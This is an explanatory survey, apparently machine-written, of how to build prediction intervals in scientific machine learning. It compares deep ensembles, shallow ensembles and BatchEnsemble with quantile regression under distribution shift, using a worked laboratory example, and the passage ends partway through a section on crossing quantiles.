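# Prediction intervals for machine learning in science: ensembles, quantile regression and sparse Gaussian processes compared

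## Prediction intervals and the ways data can shift

A regression model takes a description of a case, such as the weather around a power plant, and returns one number, such as the plant's electrical output. Models are usually trained to minimize squared error on past cases, so this number estimates the average output over many hours with that weather. The output in any single hour will differ from it. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, recommend predicting a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. A prediction interval summarizes such a distribution with a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, called the nominal level, which is commonly 95%.

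Bounds matter because people act on predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bearing with a predicted remaining life of 120 ± 15 weeks. A planner who sees only "120" might book the replacement for week 118. A planner who also sees the bounds knows that the bearing could plausibly fail in week 106, and books an earlier date. Bounds that are too narrow let bearings fail in service, while bounds that are too wide cause planners to scrap good ones. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) adds that a single number is no help in deciding when to pass a case to a person or collect more data.

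Three families of methods produce prediction intervals. Ensembles train several models and base the interval on how much their predictions differ. Quantile regression trains a model to predict the interval's bounds directly. Sparse Gaussian processes compute a probability distribution over possible functions, using a small set of locations to approximate the full dataset.

### A small example with a known answer

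Suppose a quantity y depends on one input x through y = 10 + 2x, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. A laboratory that does not know this formula has measured y at inputs from 0 to 10 and trained a model on the results. It now wants prediction intervals at two new inputs. At x = 5, in the middle of the data, the true mean is 20. At x = 14, well past the last measurement, suppose the true value is 38, exactly on the line.

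A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the ideal 95% interval at x = 5 runs from 18.04 to 21.96, a width of 3.92. More data cannot shrink this interval, because its width comes entirely from noise. A method that has to learn the line from measurements should give a slightly wider interval, and a method that gives a clearly narrower one is overconfident.

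This interval is for one new measurement, whereas a confidence interval is for the mean. If the laboratory took 25 measurements at x = 5, the confidence interval for the mean would be about ± 0.39, but the prediction interval for the 26th measurement would still be ± 2.00. The standards organisation ASTM states that the prediction interval is always the wider of the two. Engineers use the terms loosely. Nemani and colleagues, for example, call their 120 ± 15 weeks a confidence interval, although it concerns the life of one bearing.

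### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. If a model produces 1,000 intervals at the 95% level and 950 contain the measured value, coverage equals the nominal level and the intervals are calibrated. Width is the distance between an interval's two bounds.

Coverage alone is not a useful target. An interval from −1,000 to 1,000 contains the true value at both of the laboratory's inputs but would help nobody. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 interval methods on seven engineering datasets, including one about wear in a ship's gas-turbine compressor. On the compressor data, a Gaussian process with default settings, trained at speeds up to 21 knots and queried at 24 to 27, covered every true value. Its intervals, which the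 researchers called "correct but useless", were on average twice as wide as the whole range the wear coefficient takes in the data.

A method can have exactly 95% coverage and still give no information. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that ignores the data and returns the entire number line with probability 95% and nothing otherwise. Because calibration alone allows such procedures, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the goal as maximum sharpness (narrowness, for an interval) subject to calibration. Under this goal, narrowness counts in a method's favour only if its coverage is right.

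### 95% of what?

Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives each patient a 95% prediction interval for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. That 95% could mean any of three guarantees, which differ a lot in strength.

The weakest reading of 95% coverage is an average over everyone who visits the clinic. If patients under 25 make up 4% of the clinic and the doctor is wrong about every one of them, average coverage is still 95% as long as the doctor's statements hold for 99% of the rest. A stronger reading requires 95% coverage within each subgroup, such as the under-25s or the over-60s. The strongest requires 95% coverage at each input, meaning among patients with exactly the same age, history and symptoms, which is what most patients would assume the doctor meant.

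Conformal calibration, which widens or shrinks intervals according to errors on held-out cases, guarantees average coverage from finite data. The guarantee applies to any model and any distribution, provided that the held-out cases and the new ones are exchangeable (their order carries no information). It also averages over which cases land in the held-out set, which is a problem for small laboratories. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that when this set is small, the coverage a user gets falls far below the guaranteed average a considerable proportion of the time.

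Prediction intervals can also reach their target coverage within subgroups if the groups are specified in advance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the standard method, which calibrates each group separately on its own held-out cases. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method with exact coverage over any finite collection of groups. Every group needs enough calibration data, however. In the classification experiments of *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the smallest groups held a few percent of the calibration cases, and coverage in the worst group averaged 0.856 to 0.884 against a nominal 0.90. Part of that gap is sampling noise, which is large with only thirteen calibration points.

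Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage at each input and still return useful intervals. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman that a method with this guarantee for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected width at almost every input, except those that recur with positive probability. This is because, when inputs vary continuously, the data almost never contain the exact input in question, and the relation between input and output could jump there. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the impossibility by a different route.

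A compromise would be to require 95% coverage in every subgroup that holds at least a tenth of the population, without naming the subgroups beforehand. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does this essentially better than issuing 99.5% intervals to everybody, which in the laboratory's example means ± 2.81 instead of ± 1.96.

Any claim about a particular input rests on an assumption about the function, usually that it is smooth or has a known form. If the laboratory assumes a straight line with normal noise, which happens to be right here, it gets a sensible interval at every x, including 14. Measurements between 0 and 10 can support that assumption in that range, but they cannot show that the line continues beyond it.

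### Noise and ignorance

An interval can be wide for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the measured value that remains even when the input is known exactly: sensor noise, or variation in material from one specimen to the next. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function itself, which more data near the input would reduce. If θ stands for the parameters of a candidate function, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, write the total variance of a new measurement as a sum of the two:

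Var(y | x, data) = E[ Var(y | x, θ) ] + Var( E[y | x, θ] )

The first term averages the noise over the functions compatible with the data. The second measures how much the mean varies between those functions. Suppose that at some input the means given by the laboratory's candidate functions have a standard deviation of 0.75. The total variance is then 1 + 0.56 = 1.56, the standard deviation is 1.25, and the 95% interval is ± 2.45 (treating the total as normal). Because the variances add, rather than the standard deviations, a small variation between functions barely widens the interval, but a large one quickly contributes more to the width than the noise does.

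The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the formula suggests. Henning gives the example of a coin flip, where the outcome is 50/50 and the uncertainty is aleatoric if nobody measures the throw. If the throw is measured, physics determines the outcome, and the remaining uncertainty is epistemic because the model still has to learn the physics. Haußmann and colleagues accept this view for most practical noise but make an exception for quantum processes such as radioactive decay, where, on the standard theory, no extra measurement would reduce the uncertainty.

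Researchers also dispute whether "epistemic" and "reducible by more data" mean the same thing. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case where they differ. The answer depends on a single yes-or-no unknown, and no amount of data from the conditions of use gives any information about it, but one observation of another type resolves it completely. A rough everyday analogy is a thermometer with an unknown offset, where a million more readings reveal nothing about the offset but one comparison with a reference instrument reveals it fully. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. In practice, the safest habit seems to be to specify which data would help when saying that more data would.

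### Three kinds of shift

The guarantees discussed so far depend on new cases coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Its three kinds call for different responses.

Covariate shift means that some inputs become more or less frequent while the relation between input and output stays the same. A standard example is a power plant that sees a larger share of hot days than its training records contain. Suppose its intervals contain the true output on 99% of cool days and 83% of hot ones, and a quarter of the recorded days were hot. Average coverage is then 95%. In a summer when three quarters of the days are hot, it drops to 87%, even though the physics and the model have not changed, because coverage was already lower on hot days.

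Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the range of the training data, such as the ship at 24 knots or the laboratory's query at x = 14. The training data give no direct evidence about the size of the errors at these inputs, so the interval reflects the method's built-in behaviour away from data.

Conditional shift is a change in the relation between x and y. Lawal and colleagues use data from a low-cost air-quality device that stood beside a certified analyser on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. They trained on the months before December and tested on the rest. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, so the new data looked ordinary. Yet winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had altered how its signal related to the actual carbon monoxide level. If the instrument in the laboratory example drifts and every reading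 of y rises by 2, the old interval at x = 5 still runs from 18.04 to 21.96, but new readings centre on 22 and coverage falls from 95% to 48%. This drift does not show in x, so detecting it requires new measurements of y.

Real deployments mix the three kinds of shift. In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured this mixture for models that predict the exchange of carbon and water between land and air, using data from 207 measurement towers. They use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not the relation also changes. To gauge the change in inputs, they trained a classifier to tell training cases from test cases; the better it did, the larger the shift. To gauge the change in the relation, they reweighted the test cases to resemble the training inputs and checked how much the prediction error still grew. The input shift rose steadily from later years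 at familiar towers, to randomly chosen new towers, to the 40 warmest towers. The conditional shift did not follow that order. For water loss, it was pronounced in later years at familiar towers and smaller at random new ones, so training on a site does not guarantee that a model will be reliable there later.

### What to write down before building a model

Most of the choices that determine whether a prediction interval is useful come before the choice of method. Six things should be written down first.

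- The quantity. For the bearing, this is the number of weeks left for this particular bearing. The average life of its type is a different quantity with a much narrower interval.
- The level. At 95%, a plant with 200 bearings should expect about ten misses. If only early failures hurt, and misses split evenly between the two sides, about five of them matter. Whether five is acceptable is a question for whoever pays for the failures.
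- The largest useful width. If the plant shuts down for maintenance every 20 weeks, an interval 30 weeks wide cannot single out a shutdown. It is best to fix this number before any results exist, because afterwards almost any width can look reasonable.
- The unit that repeats: the engine, specimen, patient or tower that contributes many rows of data. Rows from one engine resemble each other, so a random split by row leaves the same engine on both sides and makes the errors look too small. On simulated turbofan engines, Lawal and colleagues found that calibrating by row instead of by whole engine cost 2 to 6 percentage points of coverage on new engines. It also made the intervals 10 to 30% narrower, so the worse intervals looked better.
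- The variable along which use will differ from training, such as age, temperature, speed or calendar time. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the test data along it. It need not be an input to the model; for the air-quality sensor it was the date.
- The time allowed per prediction. A maintenance planner can wait an hour for an interval, and a controller inside a feedback loop may have less than a millisecond. An ensemble of five networks needs five evaluations for every query, so this limit can rule out a method before anyone has compared its accuracy.

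## Building intervals with ensembles

The usual ensemble for neural networks is the deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and are harder to implement and slower to train. A deep ensemble needs only small changes to ordinary training code, which probably explains much of its popularity.

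### Five networks, each with a mean and a variance

Each member of a deep ensemble returns two numbers for an input x: a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Instead of squared error, it minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one training case is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant

The fraction penalizes error, but less so when the predicted variance is large. The logarithm penalizes large variances, so the network can't reduce its loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. Suppose a network misses a measurement by 2. The loss (without the constant) is 2.00 if it predicted a variance of 1, 1.19 if it predicted 4, and 1.51 if it predicted 16. The best variance is 4, the square of the error. Over many cases with similar inputs, the best variance is the average squared error, which equals the noise variance as long as the predicted mean is right.

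The recipe trains about five such networks on the full dataset. They start from different random weights and see the data in different random orders, and nothing else about them differs. For a new input, the ensemble of M networks then gives

μ\* = average of the μₘ

σ\*² = average of the σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ\*)²

The second line is the variance decomposition from the previous section (noise plus uncertainty about the function), with the five networks as the candidate functions. The combined prediction is a mixture of five normal distributions, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues approximate with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance because its quantiles are easier to compute. The 95% interval is then μ\* ± 1.96σ\*.

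Using five networks is a compromise between predictive performance and computation. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that going from one network to five lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809, while going from five to ten lowered it only to 0.789.

### The laboratory's two queries

Suppose the laboratory trains five of these networks on its measurements between 0 and 10. At x = 5 they return means of 20.1, 19.8, 20.3, 20.0 and 19.8, each with a variance of 1. The average is 20.0 and the spread of the means adds only 0.036 to the variance, so the interval is 20.0 ± 2.0. This is slightly wider than the ideal ± 1.96, as expected, because the networks' means differ.

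At x = 14 the means are 31, 33, 34, 32 and 35, and each member's variance is again 1. The means average 33, and their spread adds 2 to the variance, for a total of 3. The interval is 33 ± 3.4, or 29.6 to 36.4, which does not contain the true value of 38.

The ensemble's interval widened for the unfamiliar input to 1.7 times its width at x = 5, but the error of its central prediction rose from 0 to 5. For the interval to reach 38, the spread of the means would have had to contribute 5.5 to the variance instead of 2.

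Calculating the interval differently does not fix it. Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, divide the squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M, which gives ± 3.7. The exact quantiles of the mixture give 29.8 to 36.2, which is slightly worse. Chance variation in which networks are drawn matters more. If the members' means are normally distributed, the standard deviation computed from five of them can easily be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.7 times that of a very large ensemble.

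### Using only the spread of the means

A common shortcut is to train several ordinary networks on squared error, without a variance output, and treat the spread of their predictions as the whole uncertainty. At x = 5 this gives the laboratory 20.0 ± 0.37, an interval that would contain only about 29% of new measurements. More data make the coverage worse, because the networks agree more closely while the noise stays the same.

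Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the shortcut on a dataset for predicting a song's release year. The 80% intervals from the spread of five networks contained 20% of the test values. On data from a power plant, the shortcut scored a negative log-likelihood of 35.8 with five networks and 22.0 with ten, while one network with a variance output scored 2.8 (lower is better). But on the ship-compressor data, the shortcut did about as well as the full method. A simulator produced those data, so there was very little noise to leave out. The spread alone may therefore be defensible when the training values come from a deterministic calculation.

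However, on several of the datasets, the networks that learned only a mean predicted slightly better than those that also learned a variance. On a building-energy dataset, for example, the mean-only networks had a root-mean-square error of 1.61, compared with 2.09 for the full deep ensemble.

### Why the networks disagree, and why not by enough

The loss of a neural network has many minima. Networks trained from different random starts settle in separate minima, with regions of high loss in between, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). Near the training data, the networks must all fit the same measurements, so they give similar predictions. Away from the data, the loss does not constrain their predictions, which can diverge.

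How ensemble members extrapolate depends on their architecture. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, a ReLU network's output is made of straight segments that join where units switch on or off. Past the last joint, the output follows one straight line, so each member extrapolates at whatever slope it has near the edge of the data. This is sometimes a good guess. Lawal and colleagues trained on simulated buildings with up to 25% glazing and tested at 40%, where the average heating load was 25.4 kWh/m². The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5.

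In the laboratory's case, suppose that all five networks correctly predict 30 at x = 10 and follow straight lines from there. Their predictions of 31, 33, 34, 32 and 35 at x = 14 then imply slopes of 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.5 and 1.25, when the true slope is 2. The slopes have a standard deviation of 0.35, but all of them are too low, by 1.25 on average. The spread of the predictions and their average error both grow in proportion to the distance past x = 10, so the error stays at 3.5 times the spread. If the predicted noise stays at 1, the interval stops containing the true line at about x = 11.9 and never contains it again, even though it keeps widening.

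The networks can all be wrong in the same direction because they share the same architecture and data. A penalty on large weights, if there is one, also flattens all of them. If the last few measurements before x = 10 happened to come out low, every network would learn the same dip. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) points out that new random starts show only how much the result depends on the training procedure, not how much it would change with another sample of data. The spread among models also cannot include an error that all the models make.

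*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, adds that an ensemble never explicitly compares a query with its training inputs, so it detects an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond differently there. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests, as one possible explanation for its results, that the members' outputs may even converge in extreme extrapolation.

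Shared error matters less inside the range of the data, because the variance output grows to cover it. Jiménez and colleagues show this with a function that oscillates quickly and almost without noise for x below 0.4, then becomes smooth and noisy. Their deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members agreed, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, and the variance outputs rose to account for the errors as if they were noise. An interval built from the total could still be about the right width. But the split between the two kinds of uncertainty would be wrong, and would mislead anyone using it to decide where to collect more data, since more data would help in the oscillating region.

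Outside the training data, the variance output has no errors to learn from, so an error shared by all members of the ensemble enters neither term of the formula. This is the main reason a deep ensemble can be well calibrated on familiar inputs and overconfident on new ones. Lawal and colleagues saw this across their engineering datasets. Under the most severe shifts, the width of the ensemble's intervals still tracked the size of its errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals were too narrow and their mean coverage was only 60%. In principle a correction factor could fix this, but it would have to come from errors measured under the new conditions.

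Adding members to an ensemble does not remove an error they all share. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) shows this for networks that approximate particle-physics calculations. Averaging over the ensemble left the bias in place, and only a more expressive network reduced it significantly.

### The difficulty of learning a variance

Training the mean and the variance together creates problems of its own, which are visible in the gradients of the loss for one case:

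with respect to μ: (μ − y) / σ²

with respect to σ²: (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

A large network can fit its training data perfectly, including the noise. The error y − μ then goes to zero, and the second gradient becomes 1/(2σ²), which is always positive. Training therefore pushes the predicted variance towards zero, and faster as it shrinks, even though the data are noisy.

The first gradient has a different problem, which is that it is divided by the variance. The same error changes the mean a hundred times less when the predicted variance is 100 than when it is 1. A network that fits some region badly can therefore predict a high variance there and then stop improving its fit. This would explain the slightly worse predictions in the 2016 experiments. One remedy, β-NLL, multiplies the loss by a power of the variance to restore some of the lost gradient.

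Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, describe a third problem, which is that a network that learns only the mean may discard the information that determines the noise. If one input sets the mean and another sets only the scatter, the second doesn't help predict the mean, so it may be lost before the last layer.

They propose fitting the variance after the mean. They train an ordinary network to predict the mean and freeze it. Then, using held-out data, they fit a small linear model for each layer that predicts the variance from that layer's activations. The final prediction averages these models. Because the network has not memorized the held-out data, its errors there are of realistic size and the variance does not collapse. Using every layer provides information that the last layer may have lost.

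On most of their tasks, this did at least as well as training both outputs together. For one energy of small molecules, the negative log-likelihood was −3.46, against −2.98 for the best joint method. It did worse on California house prices, with 0.52 against 0.43 for β-NLL. The method needs little held-out data. On another molecular energy, 200 cases were enough for it to outperform the networks that had learned both outputs together. It also works on models that would take too much computation to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues added it to two chemistry models pretrained on 100 million molecules, and the negative log-likelihood for both was far better than with a constant variance.

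Their experiments also cast some doubt on the older diagnosis that joint training damages the mean. They did not see this damage when they trained the joint networks until the mean had converged. The variances were much too small but often in the right order, and one scaling factor from held-out data corrected them. The researchers suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon, at the point where the likelihood looked best.

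A variance fitted this way replaces one of the two terms in the ensemble's formula. Its components all have the same mean, so it has no term for the disagreement between networks. At x = 14, the laboratory would get a noise estimate based on a single line that is probably too flat.

### Cheaper ensembles

Several variants try to reduce the fivefold cost of a deep ensemble or to get more variety for the same price.

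Bagging, the classic technique for ensembles of decision trees, trains each member on a random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. In theory, this supplies part of what a deep ensemble lacks by showing how the result depends on the sample. But each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and neural networks benefit from more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and later studies found the same for large networks. For the laboratory, bagging would replace a shared dip near x = 10 with five different ones, but the networks would be weaker. It would also save no computation at prediction time.

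Shallow ensembles avoid most of this computation because their members share the early part of the network and differ only in the rest. Kellner and Ceriotti compared many ways of estimating uncertainty on ten standard regression datasets and recommend a shallow ensemble whose spread has been rescaled on held-out data. They value it partly because it makes it easy to carry uncertainty through to a quantity computed from several predictions. If the laboratory wants the difference between y at x = 13 and at x = 14, treating the two predictions as independent gives a standard deviation of 1.8 (leaving out the noise). Computing the difference for each network and then taking the standard deviation gives 0.35, because a network that is too flat at 13 is also too flat at 14.

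BatchEnsemble shares even more. Every layer has one weight matrix W for all members, and member k has only two vectors of its own, rₖ and sₖ, plus an optional bias bₖ. With ⊙ for element-by-element multiplication and φ for the nonlinearity, the member turns a layer's input z into

φ( (Wᵀ(z ⊙ rₖ)) ⊙ sₖ + bₖ )

For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, five separate networks need 50,000 weights, not counting biases. BatchEnsemble needs 11,000, with 10,000 shared and 200 for each of the five members.

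Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles on two tabular regression datasets. In one test, they moved the California housing cases with extreme values of two inputs from the training set to the test set. On this shifted data, scaled to run from 0 to 1, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had a root-mean-square error near 0.18, compared with 0.54 for a single network.

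The average variance between members was 0.001 for both methods on familiar data. Under shift it rose to 0.386 for the deep ensemble but only 0.073 for BatchEnsemble, whose members would be expected to disagree less because they share nearly all their weights. Both figures under shift are large next to the squared error of about 0.03. An ensemble can therefore overstate its error as well as understate it, which is a common failure and the one seen in the laboratory's result at x = 14. These averages are weak evidence about the typical interval, though, because a few extreme cases can dominate them.

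Other evidence on BatchEnsemble is mixed. Blørstad and colleagues conclude that it matches deep ensembles with far fewer parameters, but they also cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues in which it did worse than deep ensembles at classifying images. Users who rely on disagreement between ensemble members to detect unfamiliar inputs have some reason to train separate networks despite the extra parameters.

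### Does an ensemble approximate Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over functions and updates it with the data. The resulting posterior gives every function a weight, and the prediction is the weighted average over all of them. If the members of an ensemble were draws from the posterior, their spread would measure the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, given the prior.

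Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects it, while an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true. In 2020 Wilson and Izmailov replied that a deep ensemble roughly approximates Bayesian averaging. The posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks, and five networks trained from different starting points reach several of them, whereas most approximate Bayesian methods explore the area around only one.

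The objection to this is that training networks to minimize a loss puts them at the minima, which are the peaks of the posterior, instead of distributing them in proportion to the posterior probability. So even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, accepts both points. It adds that ensembles modified to converge to the posterior have not outperformed ordinary ones, possibly because the networks have so many minima to explore.

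That last claim has at least one counterexample, *Stein Variational Newton Neural Network Ensembles* (Flöge, Moeed and Fortuin, 2024). Its method trains the members jointly, with a term that pushes them apart to keep them from gathering around one peak, and uses the curvature of the loss to guide each step. It had a better likelihood than an ordinary ensemble on all of the paper's small regression datasets except the ship-compressor data. In a one-dimensional test, the ordinary ensemble was overconfident outside the data, and the new method was less so. However, the networks were small, and computing curvature for large ones takes a lot of computation. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (November 2026) still describes deep ensembles as hardly accepted as a Bayesian method.

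Settling this would be less useful than it seems to someone who needs an interval. Even exact Bayesian inference gives poor intervals if its prior is wrong, and at x = 14 the prior largely determines the interval.

### Would one larger network do as well?

A stronger objection to ensembles is that they may offer nothing that a bigger single network would not. The argument rests on an identity that the laboratory's numbers illustrate. At x = 14, the five networks miss 38 by 7, 5, 4, 6 and 3, so their average squared error is 27. The ensemble's prediction misses by 5, a squared error of 25. The difference of 2 equals the variance of the five means, and this equality always holds. The spread therefore measures how much better the average is than a typical member, but contains no information about the ensemble's own squared error.

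In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether a single larger network improves on a small one by the same amount as an ensemble does, and on the same inputs. They compared an ensemble of four copies of an image classifier with one network of the same type, four times as wide. The two were about equally accurate overall, and their improvements over a single small network correlated at 0.81 across individual images. On a new set of test images, the correlation was 0.76.

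They also tested the belief that members disagree more on unfamiliar data. This was true on average, but among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. In a case where they could compute exact Bayesian inference, it did show more variance on unfamiliar data in the same comparison. They concluded that an ensemble's members should not be treated as true draws from the posterior.

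These experiments were on classification, but later theory covers regression. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random feature models, which behave like networks whose last layer alone is trained. They proved that, with more features than data points and little or no regularization, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The variance between members then equals the expected squared difference between a model of finite width and the infinitely wide one. It therefore estimates how much the prediction would change with a bigger model, but not, in general, how much it would change with more data, which is what epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean.

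One argument for ensembles is that their average is guaranteed, by the identity above, to be at least as good as a typical member, whereas a larger network has no such guarantee. Abe and colleagues note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random feature models cannot fully explain neural networks. Their theoretical result also does not cover ensembles of models with fewer parameters than data points, where the classical statistical reading of the spread is better justified. On the California housing data, the ensemble's error under shift was a third of the single network's, but Blørstad and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with a larger single network, so the result does not show whether an ensemble would beat one.

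Accuracy aside, a single network of any size returns only one mean, so it provides no spread of predictions. An ensemble's spread may measure sensitivity to model size rather than a lack of data, but on Lawal and colleagues' engineering datasets it still ranked the errors fairly well. That supports using it to decide which predictions to check first. It is much harder to justify using the unadjusted spread as the width of a 95% interval on unfamiliar inputs.

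## Building intervals with quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the two bounds of an interval directly, whereas a deep ensemble estimates a mean and a variance and then assumes a normal distribution. The τ-quantile of a distribution is the value that a measurement falls below with probability τ, so a 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. For the laboratory's measurements at x = 5, these quantiles are 18.04 and 21.96.

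One can find a quantile of a list of numbers by sorting the list. This doesn't work when the quantile depends on an input x, because there is rarely more than one measurement at any exact x. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, avoided this problem by writing the quantile as the solution of a minimization, which extends to linear models in the same way that squared error extends the average to a fitted line. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces the loss function they minimized back at least to Edgeworth in 1888, and economists were using it to fit medians in the 1950s. As far as Koenker knows, though, nobody before the 1970s thought other quantiles were worth modelling.

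### The pinball loss

For a predicted quantile q and a measured value y, the pinball loss is

τ (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) (q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 1.9 for a value 2 above the prediction and 0.1 for a value 2 below it. Because the loss is 19 times as large for a value above the prediction as for one the same distance below, a high prediction that few values exceed minimizes the total loss. At τ = 0.5, the loss is the same on both sides, and the median minimizes it.

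To see that the minimizer is exactly the τ-quantile, let F(q) be the probability that y falls below q. The expected loss is

τ ∫ (y − q) dF(y) over y > q, plus (1 − τ) ∫ (q − y) dF(y) over y < q

Raising q by a tiny amount saves τ per unit for every value above q and costs 1 − τ per unit for every value below it. The derivative is therefore

−τ (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) F(q) = F(q) − τ

which is zero when F(q) = τ. Suppose the laboratory puts its upper bound at x = 5 too low, at 21. Then 84.1% of measurements fall below the bound, the derivative is 0.841 − 0.975 = −0.134, and raising the bound reduces the loss. This continues up to 21.96.

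The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. In practice, the average loss over the training cases replaces the expected loss, and q becomes the output of a model that takes x as input. Almost any model that can minimize squared error can minimize this loss instead.

### Networks, boosted trees and forests

A neural network can have one output per quantile. Lawal and colleagues used three outputs, for the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles, and trained them together on the pinball loss. This takes one training run and one evaluation per query, while a deep ensemble takes five of each.

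Boosted trees need a separate model for each quantile. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, called leaves, and returns one number for each leaf. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each reducing the loss left by the earlier ones. Because each leaf stores a single number, Lawal and colleagues fitted the LightGBM package three times, once for each quantile.

The third implementation, the quantile regression forest, is fitted without the pinball loss. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees trained by bagging. An ordinary forest keeps only the average of the training values in each leaf, but the method in *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen, 2006) keeps all the values. A new input lands in one leaf of every tree, and the training cases in those leaves receive weights. Suppose there are two trees, and the input shares a leaf with four training cases in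 one and five in the other. A case in both leaves gets a weight of (1/4 + 1/5)/2 = 0.225, a case in only the smaller leaf gets 0.125, and a case in only the larger one gets 0.1. The forest then sorts the cases by measured value and adds up their weights from the lowest. The 2.5% quantile is the value at which the running total reaches 0.025, and the other quantiles come from the same list.

In 2006 Meinshausen compared the forest with linear quantile regression and single quantile trees on five small datasets, at seven levels from 0.5% to 99.5%. No competitor was significantly better than the forest on any dataset. Linear models with interaction terms did surprisingly well at moderate levels but worse at the extreme levels that intervals need. On Boston house prices, 496 of 506 values (98%) fell inside their 95% intervals, slightly too many. In Lawal and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the forest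 also had the best average coverage of the three implementations on familiar data.

### Noise of any shape

The main advantage of quantile regression is that the two bounds need not be symmetric. Suppose the laboratory's instrument sometimes reads far too high but never far too low. At x = 5 its readings start at 19 and have an exponential tail above that, with the same mean of 20 and standard deviation of 1 as before. The normal interval, 18.04 to 21.96, still contains 94.8% of the readings, so it would pass a coverage check. But its lower bound is almost a full unit below any possible reading, and all of its misses are on the high side. The interval between the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, 19.03 to 22.69, is narrower and splits the misses evenly. The difference would matter a great deal to a planner if the quantity were the life of a bearing, with a long tail of early failures.

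The width can also change with the input. Meinshausen found that next-day ozone levels were up to five times easier to predict on some days than on others. A deep ensemble's variance output can also make the interval wider or narrower depending on the input, but a method that adds one constant margin to every prediction cannot.

Quantiles are also robust to outliers. Koenker points out that changing values above the median does not affect it, provided they stay above it, and the same is true of any quantile. If a misplaced decimal point turns one of the laboratory's 100 readings at x = 5 from 23 into 230, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 21, but the 97.5% quantile stays the same because 23 was already above it.

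### Bounds that cross

Quantiles that are fitted separately can cross. For example, the estimated 75% quantile can fall below the estimated median, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) distinguishes crossing due to estimation error, which more data would reduce, from crossing due to a model of the wrong form, which more data would not fix. With linear models, any two fitted lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, but this matters only if they cross at an input someone will use.

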